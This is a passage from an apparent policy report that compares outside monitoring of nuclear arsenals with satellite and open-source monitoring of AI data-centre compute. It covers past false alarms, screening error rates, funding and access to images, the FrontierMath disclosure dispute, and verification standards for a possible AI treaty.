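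Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, compared the 3,000 figure with China's stock of fissile material. An arsenal of that size would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium, and China had about 1.8 tonnes. It would also need 45 to 75 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and China had about 16. Kristensen's own estimate was 240 warheads. He also checked a valley that the study had identified as a base for mobile missiles and found the roads and tunnel entrances too narrow for the launchers.

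Lewis and Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists traced the sources for Karber's warhead numbers. Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) reconstructs how they reached his slides:

1. In 1986 an American, Bradley Hahn, published an estimate of China's arsenal in the magazine Navy International.
2. In 1995 a Hong Kong magazine, The Trend, apparently copied Hahn's numbers with small changes.
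3. A mathematics professor summarised the article on Usenet, an early internet forum, and mistakenly described its source as a leaked Chinese military document.
4. An anonymous user, whose Chinese pseudonym meant "Mark Twain", added an inaccurate list of Chinese nuclear plants.
5. Chinese bloggers discussed the resulting essay, and Karber cited the bloggers.

The apparent Chinese evidence that had reached Washington was an old American estimate. Kulacki discovered this partly by searching back issues of The Trend in a Hong Kong library.

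Karber changed his slides but kept the same source. Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, found that a new version of the slides attributed a figure of 2,350 warheads to Chinese data from 1995 and cited a blog post whose first sentence credited The Trend. The Post did not print the letters from Lewis and Kulacki. In August 2012 the head of US Strategic Command, General Robert Kehler, rejected the high estimates and put China's arsenal at "several hundred" warheads (quoted in Kristensen, *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*).

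The critics were right about the size of China's stockpile but less accurate about its growth. In 2011 Kristensen, citing American intelligence, wrote that no vast expansion was in sight. Ten years later he and other outside researchers found 320 new missile silos in China. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* that China had about 600 warheads, more than double the earlier number but still a fifth of Karber's.

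### An open case at Wollo-ri

Lewis was on the other side of a dispute in July 2020. *Wollo-ri Nuclear Facility*, which he wrote with Dill, Laboon and others, identified a walled compound near Pyongyang as a suspected nuclear warhead factory. The compound had a strong security perimeter, blocks of flats inside the wall, monuments that the group linked to unpublicised visits by North Korea's leaders, and possibly an underground section. The group had seen some of these features at Kangson, which they had identified two years earlier as a probable enrichment plant. A book by Ankit Panda, then forthcoming, also reported that American intelligence believed there was a warhead facility near Wollo-ri.

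In their written analysis, they conceded that satellite images showed little about the compound's specific role. But in CNN's *New satellite imagery shows activity at suspected North Korean nuclear facility* (2020), Lewis said, "It's still making nuclear weapons."

Bogle (2020) examined each piece of evidence in *Wollo-ri*. The compound has three entrances, while every other known or suspected North Korean nuclear facility has only one direct entrance. Its monuments are a tower and a mural, neither of which is a type that commemorates a visit. Bogle had counted at least 5,175 such towers across the country. A fish farm at Samchon also has a wall, on-site housing and several monuments. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, said the report contained no clear evidence that the site was nuclear, and South Korean officials dismissed it.

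Bogle claimed only that the evidence was too weak, not that the site was harmless. That seems fair. The strongest evidence was the intelligence assessment reported in Panda's book, and outsiders could not examine that assessment. The claim that the compound makes warheads remains unproven, and a better photograph of the roof probably wouldn't prove or disprove it.

### Three hidden sites among 30,000 buildings

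Analysts who check enough buildings for signs of a hidden site will find some innocent ones that have those signs, as happened with the fish farm.

Suppose monitors screen 30,000 buildings, the upper end of Pilz and Heim's estimate of the number of data centres above 0.1 MW, and three of them are hidden sites. The test finds 95 per cent of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

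3 × 0.95 ≈ 3 true leads

29,997 × 0.01 ≈ 300 false leads

The test classifies 99 per cent of buildings correctly, but a building it flags has less than a 1 per cent chance of being a hidden site. The table shows what happens if the monitors apply further tests, each equally accurate and independent of the others, to the buildings still under suspicion.

| Tests | Hidden sites flagged (average) | Other buildings flagged (average) | Chance that a flagged building is a hidden site | Chance of catching all three |
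|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 300 | 0.9% | 86% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 3 | 47% | 74% |
| 3 | 2.57 | 0.03 | 99% | 63% |

The second test greatly reduces false alarms, but each additional test makes monitors more likely to miss a real site. The second test can be slow and expensive because monitors need to run it on only about 300 buildings.

The result depends on the tests making unrelated mistakes. If the first looks for large cooling units and the second for heat, both may flag a hospital. If half of the 300 false leads passed the second test, a building flagged by both tests would still have less than a 2 per cent chance of being a hidden site. Krüger's phone calls were a good second test of the mill at Hasakah because what an engineer remembered did not depend on the shape of the roof.

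An insider's tip can help even more than a second test. If the tip narrows the search to 100 buildings, one of which is the hidden site, the first test alone produces about one true lead and one false one.

### Fairwater and DeepSeek

The clearest false reading in AI is Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for one building at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin. Epoch AI had mistaken the building's condensers for cooling towers. That much power would, at the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten assume, be enough for about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at all its sites in December 2025. Epoch AI found the mistake itself and now describes it in its published methodology.

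An error of a factor of two is easier to miss than a larger one. The same methodology still includes the Omaha example, which seems to compare one building's cooling with a permit figure for two buildings.

Other corrections are more routine. Epoch AI's June estimate for the first Google building at Omaha, for example, was more than 60 per cent higher than its September estimate. Judged by the September estimate, anyone who had used the June figure to accuse Google of exceeding a limit would have relied on a number that was too high.

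The dispute over DeepSeek was much more public. In December 2024 the company reported that training V3 had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, many headlines treated the figure as the full cost of catching up with American companies. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. They regained about half the loss the next day.

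The opposite claim had even less support. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100 chips, which it could not discuss because of export controls, but he offered no evidence. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought only around 10,000 were H100s and many of the rest were weaker versions made for China. It estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion.

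These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek said only that it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and a company can own many more chips than it uses for one run. In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed in material accompanying a peer-reviewed Nature article that it also owned A100s, an older Nvidia chip that American rules restrict. It has not published a full inventory.

The size of that inventory would matter a great deal for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. At 40 per cent efficiency, 2,048 H100-class chips would take almost 39 years to reach the limit, while 50,000 would take 19 months.

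### What a mistake can cost

In the most serious nuclear example, Iraq, governments made the false claims. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that letters purporting to show a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The public correction came from the most authoritative body available, but it did not stop a government that had other reasons to go to war.

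Outside groups' errors have done less visible harm. Iran and the other powers reached their nuclear deal in July 2015 despite the story about Lavizan-3. In January 2013 Congress ordered a military report on how to "neutralize" China's tunnels, according to Asian Defence News' *New U.S. Law Seeks Answers On Chinese Nuke Tunnels* (2013). But the tunnels were real, so the order does not prove that Congress believed they held 3,000 warheads. The mistake about Sanjarian mainly damaged the monitors' credibility, since it gave Iranian officials an easy way to dismiss questions about a place where weapons work had happened.

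No false alarm about a data centre has led to war or sanctions, and without a treaty there is no violation to punish. A false alarm is more likely to speed up the AI race. A company or government that wrongly believes a rival is secretly ahead may buy more chips and do less testing, and a later correction won't undo that.

Under a treaty, a false alarm could quickly become dangerous. A state that believed the other side was cheating could resume training, and a site the size of Google's in Omaha could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Correcting the false alarm in the Kara Sea case took more than two months. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because if the alarm is true, the forbidden run may finish before anyone confirms it.

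Claims about AI can also move markets far more than most claims about nuclear activity. Someone who bets against a chip company's shares could profit from a false story within a day, even if analysts refute it within a week. This gives people with no interest in the treaty a reason to plant false claims.

### Which safeguards have worked

Korda (2026) warns in *Eyes in the Sky* that analysts without proper training could spread "reckless or incorrect analyses", and calls for formal training in ethics and quality control. Other safeguards are already common among careful analysts. The evidence for them comes from individual cases, so it shows that they can work more clearly than it shows how often they do.

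| Safeguard | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim against physical limits | China's plutonium ruled out 3,000 warheads | Misses errors that give a plausible result |
| Publishing data and methods | Outsiders could locate the Kara Sea shock themselves | Can expose a confidential source |
| Tracing a number to its origin | Kulacki found the magazine behind the warhead figures | Slow, and some sources are secret |
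| Outside review before publication | Little direct evidence from these cases | Reviewers may share the analyst's suspicions |
| Stating confidence | Lets others score past estimates | Journalists may drop the caveats |
| Correcting visibly | The Associated Press reported Grobe's account | May reach fewer people than the original claim |
| Training | None yet for fewer errors | Takes years |

Checks against physical limits and published data have the best record. Stated confidence is useful mainly over the long run, when analysts can compare their estimates with the truth. Korda recounts that in 2010 Kristensen and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 American warheads when the government disclosed that it had 5,113. Such accuracy is a reason to give a group's next estimate more trust, although it does not guarantee that the group will be as accurate about Chinese warheads.

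Specialists face a harder choice over whether to publish a suspicion. The Middlebury researchers first noticed Wollo-ri in 2015 and kept quiet for five years because they could not tell what the site did. But after Hasakah, Lewis argued that the Associated Press had helped the field by reporting the suspicion, because officials were already passing the rumour around and nobody could refute it while it stayed private. He compared the rumour with a false alarm in 2005, when American officials expected a North Korean nuclear test. Talk of a nonexistent reviewing stand for spectators spread among them without ever appearing in a formal briefing, and some even called the stand "luxurious".

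Lewis's argument is persuasive when a rumour already influences policy and outsiders have some way to test it. Outsiders could check the mill at Hasakah because it had a website, named suppliers and an engineer who was willing to talk. A falsely accused data centre owner might have only computer logs and customer contracts to show what the chips were doing, and would be reluctant to publish either. The owner would probably need an inspector to disprove the accusation.

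## Funding, access to images and independence

Before demanding an inspection because of an outsider's claim, a government would want to know how independent the outsider was. That depends on who pays for the work, who supplies the data and who chooses the targets. These are separate questions, so a university team that takes no government money may still depend on a satellite company for its images. None of them measures accuracy. The Institute for Science and International Security was right about Natanz and wrong about Sanjarian, though it was no less independent in the second case.

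### Who pays for nuclear monitoring

Nuclear monitoring has few paying customers, so much of it has depended on a handful of foundations. The largest, the MacArthur Foundation, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Politico reported that MacArthur had been paying more than half the annual budget of some programmes. Korda credits the Andrew Carnegie Foundation with helping the Federation of American Scientists start a training course for nuclear analysts. Korda also writes that satellite images can be too expensive for individual researchers.

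Foundations clearly affect how much monitoring gets done, but donors' effect on the findings is harder to show. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined the funding of 45 leading foreign-policy think tanks and interviewed analysts and grant managers. They found that money from governments and companies with an interest in nuclear weapons was common, and that it led some analysts to censor themselves. Their study is mostly about policy advice, though, and a donor would probably find it harder to influence a count of missile silos, because anyone with the same picture can repeat the count.

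Governments can also withdraw their funding. In 2025, after a change of administration, the US State Department stopped funding a Yale University laboratory that had used satellite images to help trace Ukrainian children taken to Russia.

### A request to withhold images

Governments are often the largest buyers of commercial satellite images, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, the report of a 2023 workshop at Princeton. Vendors commonly vet customers for their knowledge, skills and accountability. Vetting may keep out careless users, but it favours established groups.

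A government can also buy a satellite's imaging time. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available capacity of the only commercial satellite that could take detailed pictures of Afghanistan. Germany has since bought exclusive use of some satellite capacity for its civil authorities, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026).

American satellite companies need a federal licence, which lets the government order them to withhold images for national security. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used this power. During the 2026 war with Iran, a government request was enough to get images withheld. The table combines that account with Shakil's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026), Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026),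 and Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What Planet Labs did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Held back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days |
| 11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days and the area to all of Iran |
| 4 April | Withheld images indefinitely, back to 9 March, at the US government's request |
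| By 4 July | Reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March |
| By November | Had only partly restored access to images of the Middle East |

In March, Planet and its competitor Vantor, which both have federal contracts, said no government had ordered their limits on Middle East imagery, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April, Planet told customers that the government had asked all American providers to withhold images voluntarily. Vantor said nobody in government had contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing policy.

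Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to choose targets. Sam Lair, an analyst at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay would achieve that and guessed that the indefinite delay had more to do with embarrassment. The images had been embarrassing because news organisations had used them to show that an American strike had probably hit a school, which the Pentagon initially disputed.

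Journalists found some substitutes. Iran had published its own satellite images of damage to American bases, and reporters at The Washington Post compared them with older Planet images and free, less detailed European ones. The Iranian images appeared to be genuine. Working partly from them, the reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, including ten that Iran's images had not shown.

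The restrictions also affected AI monitoring, because they covered the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna was building its Ajman data centre. Europe's free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse for counting cooling fans. A two-week delay hardly matters for a building that takes more than a year to complete, but after a gap of several months, an analyst who sees finished cooling equipment may not be able to tell when the site started up.

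Epoch AI buys images taken by the European company Airbus through an American reseller, Apollo Mapping. In October the reseller wrote that it had been unable to deliver high-resolution images of certain zones over the previous six months. Its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* says that most of the difficulty was in the Middle East, that the zones included some places in Europe and North America, and that they had since shrunk considerably. Apollo Mapping did not list the places, and nothing suggests that anyone drew the zones to hide data centres. Under an AI treaty, however, a government could call its data centres potential military targets and likewise ask vendors to withhold images of them.

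Such a request would work best if analysts depended on vendors in one country. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped covering. But an American analyst who buys from a Chinese company depends on the Chinese government instead.

### The selective gaze

Even analysts with enough money and access to images have to choose where to look. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for satellite images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, monthly images of ten square kilometres around each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about $180,000 a year. Photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost $144 million. Outsiders therefore mostly look at places they already have a reason to suspect.

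The Princeton workshop's report says nuclear monitoring tends to focus on countries that already worry leaders in the United States and allied states. It calls this a "selective gaze", a phrase from a 2018 paper on satellite-based activism by Delf Rothe and David Shim. The report describes a cycle in which a government's concern about an adversary leads analysts to buy images of that country and publish their findings in the media. Politicians then call for an investigation, which raises new questions for analysts to pursue. The report warns that people elsewhere may see this scrutiny as lopsided and trust it less.

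Defenders can reply that secretive states need outside scrutiny most. The United States has published the size of its nuclear stockpile, so another estimate adds little, whereas China has published almost nothing. Korda writes that outside estimates have opened debate about nuclear weapons in closed countries such as China, and that they let diplomats discuss arsenals with foreign counterparts without revealing secrets. Some monitors also study their own government. The Natural Resources Defense Council began its *Nuclear Weapons Databook* with American forces, and the Federation of American Scientists still counts American warheads.

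This is a good reason to study China, but secrecy doesn't fully explain the pattern. Israel also keeps its nuclear weapons secret, but from the late 1990s until 2020, American rules barred US companies from selling images of the country sharper than two metres per pixel. An analyst who wanted to study Dimona as closely as Natanz had to find a foreign supplier or use less detailed images. The US government therefore influenced which secretive states outsiders could examine closely.

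### Tearline

The American government openly sponsors the Tearline Project. Through it, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the military and intelligence services, works with universities and non-profits to produce unclassified reports that anyone can read. Members of the agency and the armed services review each report. The NGA's *2025 Yearbook* states that the agency has no editorial control and that reviewers comment only on methods, grammar and clarity.

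According to the yearbook, the topics should also be of value to the agency and the federal government. Seven of the nine articles published in 2025 concern China, Russia, North Korea or Chinese-owned mines in Africa, and the other two are about Myanmar and Syria. None examines an American site, though this is partly because American intelligence agencies face legal limits on domestic work. This choice of topics fits the workshop's critique well, even if the agency never edits the articles.

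Sponsored work can still be open to checking. In one of the articles, Jack Johnson of Middlebury College used 494 free European radar images to automatically count large ships near the North Korean port of Nampo. He compared the automated count with a manual one for 52 randomly chosen images and found an average error of 0.81 ships per image. The data are public, so a reader who distrusts the agency can repeat the count.

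### The same tests for AI monitors

| Project | Who pays | Who supplies the data | Who chooses the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tearline | NGA | Free and commercial satellites, other public sources | Outside authors, on topics useful to the US government |
| Epoch AI's data centre database | Mostly philanthropic donors | Airbus through Apollo Mapping, permit offices, the companies themselves | Epoch AI, starting with the largest sites |
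| Federation of American Scientists' data centre study | A GovAI fellowship | Airbus, Sentinel-2, Google Earth, public documents | The study's author |
| SemiAnalysis's data centre model | Companies that buy it | Satellite images and other sources | SemiAnalysis, for its customers |

Epoch AI's largest donor has been Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gave Epoch AI almost $7 million in 2023. In 2019 it gave $55 million to launch CSET, which studies the Chinese military's AI contracts. It has also been a major supporter of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding work on AI, as MacArthur did with nuclear weapons, several of the main public sources on AI would lose much of their income at once.

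Krawec's data centre study supports Epoch AI's power estimates for Colossus, but it is not an independent check because Krawec had worked on Epoch AI's database.

Epoch AI's choice of targets differs from the nuclear pattern. It began with American data centres because the United States has many of the largest sites and publishes useful permits. Research on smuggled chips and Chinese military contracts comes largely from Washington think tanks interested in export controls, and its choice of targets looks much more like the nuclear pattern.

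### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over Epoch AI's independence was about a mathematics test. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark that tests AI models on very difficult, unpublished problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

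OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and in January 2025 people began to complain publicly. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organisation should have been more open and should have negotiated harder over its contract, which had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of them for independent testing.

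In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10 per cent, which shows that it was willing to publish a result that was awkward for a customer. The score does not show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI's earlier test had probably used more computation, and both the model and the set of problems had changed.

The secrecy clause did more damage than the money, because readers can treat OpenAI's score with caution only if they know that OpenAI paid for the test. A secret contract over data centre estimates would be more serious. The company that signed it could learn what outsiders were able to detect before they published it, and adjust its buildings or its announcements.

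### Donors, customers and employers

Iran and North Korea do not fund the groups that monitor their nuclear sites, and the groups' analysts rarely go on to work for either government. In AI, the monitored companies and their investors can donate to the groups that monitor them, buy their services or later hire their analysts.

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, and invested early in Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates the compute of both companies. There is no public evidence that these ties have influenced the estimates. Outsiders could look for any influence by comparing Epoch AI's errors for these companies with its errors for others, but they would need many more confirmed figures than the companies have published.

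The companies are also likely customers for information about one another. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI laboratories can use satellite images to follow their competitors' construction, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model instead of publishing it. Paying customers have more reason to want accurate figures than donors with a cause do, but they may also want to keep those figures from the public.

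Jobs may create a stronger conflict of interest than donations, because AI companies can pay far more than non-profits. In 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models. Its early investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Nobody has shown that commercial prospects affected their work at Epoch AI, but an analyst who hopes to join or sell to an AI company has a reason not to accuse it of breaking a treaty. Monitors could reduce this conflict by disclosing an analyst's job negotiations and giving their cases to someone else.

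### Government ties and distance

People who favour government ties expect them to bring access, corrections and a better chance that officials will act. People who write for Tearline do get experienced reviewers. The Princeton workshop's report also says outside monitors badly need funding, and that organising them into a more formal profession might help them get it from states.

The evidence on corrections is weaker. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the Chinese missile silos that outsiders found in 2021, even though Kristensen, whose work led to the discovery, had never worked for the US government. An independent legal group also needed no government contract to take its case against the turbines in Memphis to regulators and the courts. Officials seem to respond to outsiders when the evidence is good or the law compels them to.

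The main arguments for keeping monitors at a distance from government are that it leaves them free to contradict officials and makes them more credible abroad. In June 2025 American officials said that strikes had devastated Iran's nuclear programme. Jeffrey Lewis and David Albright disagreed, partly on the basis of commercial satellite images. Lewis said that the strikes did not seem to have touched Iran's highly enriched uranium, Michigan Public (2025) reported. His institute is part of Middlebury, which had a limited tie to the government through its contributions to Tearline that year. That tie did not stop the institute's researchers from contradicting officials, but the case is weaker evidence about groups that get most of their income from government contracts.

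Albright's Institute for Science and International Security depended on others more for its data than for its conclusions. Its *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* combined commercial images with reports from the IAEA and the Israeli military, which had carried out the strikes.

Independence from their own government has sometimes helped monitors gain access abroad. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismographs near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The American government was not seeking a complete test ban at the time, and Soviet leaders had a political interest in showing that outsiders could verify one. They would probably not have offered the same access to an American intelligence agency.

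Chinese officials might similarly prefer Epoch AI's figures to a Tearline report, though both come from Americans. They could check part of either by buying another picture of an American site and counting the cooling units, much as The Washington Post checked Iran's images. They could not check the type of chip inside this way, so who had paid for the work and who had supplied the data would matter much more to them for that part of the estimate.

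## When public findings count as verification

Even an estimate that Washington and Beijing both trusted would not settle whether someone had broken a treaty. Gallagher (2002), in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, defines verification broadly as any process for assessing whether parties meet their obligations. An outsider's finding can count in such a process only if there is an agreed rule, a body entitled to judge, a standard of proof and enough time to respond.

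In 2002 an exile group and a Washington institute publicised Iran's nuclear site at Natanz. They had no authority over Iran, but their claim prompted an inquiry by the IAEA, which did. Its inspectors first visited in February 2003. Iran said it had not yet been obliged to declare the building, but the inspectors found nuclear material and experiments that Iran should have reported. Based on the inspectors' evidence, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the first public claim.

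Vanunu's photographs of Dimona led to no such inquiry, because Israel was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A body that can judge violations may still be unable to enforce its judgment. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the IAEA inspects and evaluates but leaves punishment to the Security Council and individual states. In 2021, members of the chemical weapons treaty suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating it, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia has a veto. Zia Mian has suggested that the International Court of Justice could judge such disputes instead. A response from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) questioned whether the court would be quick or effective enough.

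### Three inspections or seven

Verification is usually considered adequate if it would probably reveal any violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other parties to respond. Governments have to decide what "probably" and "large enough" mean.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect some of the sites of suspicious shocks. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

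*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that American officials had started from 20 inspections, enough to cover a fifth of the unidentified shocks on Soviet territory. They later treated eight to ten as sufficient, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev replied to Kennedy that he thought inspections unnecessary and was offering two or three only to get an agreement (Kennedy, 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*).

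If 20 inspections covered a fifth of the unidentified shocks, there were about 100 a year. Suppose five were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. With three inspections, they would have a 14 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site, and with seven, a 31 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious shocks. But even a seismologist who calculated these odds perfectly could not say which was good enough, since a 14 per cent risk of exposure might deter a cautious Soviet leader, while an American senator might find 31 per cent far too low.

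Daley draws the same lesson from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification: technical evidence limits the plausible answers, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Gallagher also notes that a government may demand strict verification because it wants confidence in compliance or because it wants the negotiations to fail. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, worried about undetected Soviet tests but wanted the United States to keep testing. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

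Khrushchev had something other than secret tests to hide from inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. Their treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspections. Gallagher points out that the treaty does not mention verification, because each superpower could detect the forbidden tests by itself.

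### What counts as proof

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American seismologists could estimate the size of a Soviet explosion to within a factor of two, meaning 95 per cent of their estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how U.S. administrations differed in their treatment of this error. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered it acceptable. They reasoned that a series of oversized tests would show up as a pattern, and that a single one would bring the Soviet Union little military benefit. The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with a stricter one, "effective" verification, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*. The administration repeatedly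 accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, although random error could explain the few estimates above the limit.

The American estimates were also too high on average. Rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves more than rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looks bigger than an equal one in Nevada. An Air Force review panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests.

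In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans demonstrate their preferred method of measuring the size of a nuclear explosion, which uses a cable buried beside the bomb. The cable method gave 155 to 163 kilotons for the American explosion, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismographs measured 140 kilotons. American officials said the test had complied. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which campaigned for a test ban, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also concluded that well-calibrated seismographs would be about as accurate as the cable.

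A limit on compute would raise the same problem, because outsiders' estimates are rough enough that some compliant sites would appear to exceed it. The 1974 treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. An AI treaty could specify how far above the limit an estimate must be to justify an inspection, and what further evidence would prove a violation. Without such rules, a government could accept an estimate one year and treat a similar one as proof of cheating the next.

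### Seismographs in Kazakhstan

In 1986 a private group, the NRDC, helped reduce the technical uncertainty. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran 1987) describes an agreement Cochran had negotiated for the group to demonstrate seismic monitoring inside the Soviet Union. According to a later account by Cochran and a co-author, the opportunity came in October 1985, when Evgeny Velikhov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could put seismographs around the main Soviet test site.

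According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, American university scientists set up the first of three seismic stations on 9 July 1986 and staffed the stations jointly with Soviet colleagues. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests, so the stations at first recorded other events. In September 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions to find out how sensitive the stations were and how well seismic waves travelled.

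The agreement also provided for stations near the American test site in Nevada. But the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that American officials would not let Soviet scientists visit the locations, on the grounds that the scientists did not represent their government.

The project showed that the Soviet Union would now accept foreign instruments and scientists near its most sensitive test site. It also provided data the American government had declined a chance to collect. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk in Russia, then withdrew the offer after the Soviet Union accepted. Stations inside a country can record several kinds of seismic wave. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that combining three independent measurements, each accurate to a factor of two, reduces the error to a factor of 1.5.

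The project did not change the American position on a complete test ban. The Reagan administration continued to allege violations, and the NRDC had no official role in judging them. The stations improved monitoring and made it harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never allow access, but governments still had to agree on the verification rules.

Researchers could run a similar trial for AI before any treaty exists. A few data centre owners could let outsiders estimate their compute and then reveal the true figures, which would show how accurate the outsiders' methods are. Daley favours joint testing before governments commit to positions. He cites an international group of scientific experts that spent two decades developing methods for the eventual nuclear test ban treaty, but warns that there isn't that much time for AI.

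### Open sources at the IAEA

According to Krawec, the IAEA evaluates each state roughly once a year using three kinds of evidence: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and other information, including open sources. Analysts compare the three, so a news article about an unfamiliar laboratory can prompt them to check whether the state has declared it.

Software searches the web for keywords related to nuclear work and adds new articles, scientific papers, company announcements, photographs and social media posts to an internal database twice a day. It labels each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and predicts its relevance. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the labels and discarding what they don't need.

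In her review of 24 IAEA tools, Krawec judged the AI version of each by its technical, institutional and political feasibility and by how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source database | Public database of model releases, papers, patents, chip shipments and company disclosures | High | Researchers could build it without permission from governments or developers |
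| Voluntary reports | Extra company disclosures, such as compute use and outside audits | Medium | Companies must be willing |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low | No international body has the power to demand it |

These ratings describe how easily each tool could be introduced, not how much it would reveal. A hardware inventory would list the number and type of chips, which outsiders can rarely see. The database is feasible because it requires nothing from the companies, but for the same reason it would contain little that they want to hide.

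The IAEA can also compare its database with declarations and inspections. AI has few equivalents of these, and will have few until a treaty creates them. An AI database could still be useful on the day a treaty took effect, because it would give inspectors a history of each site that didn't come from the site's owner. Epoch AI's databases of chips and data centres already provide part of that history.

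### A body to receive findings about AI

No international body can currently receive a finding about AI compute and decide whether a state has broken a limit. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 33 arms control treaties and found that two-party treaties nearly always let the parties inspect each other, while almost half of the arrangements in larger treaties used inspectors from an institution. The paper recommends a new institution for a multilateral AI treaty, partly because its findings would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

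They also found that states tend not to request special inspections of a suspected violator that has a powerful ally. They would therefore let unusual compute data trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. Public findings could also trigger inspections, but the institution would need to screen them first. Otherwise, anyone with a forged document could send inspectors into a competitor's data centre.

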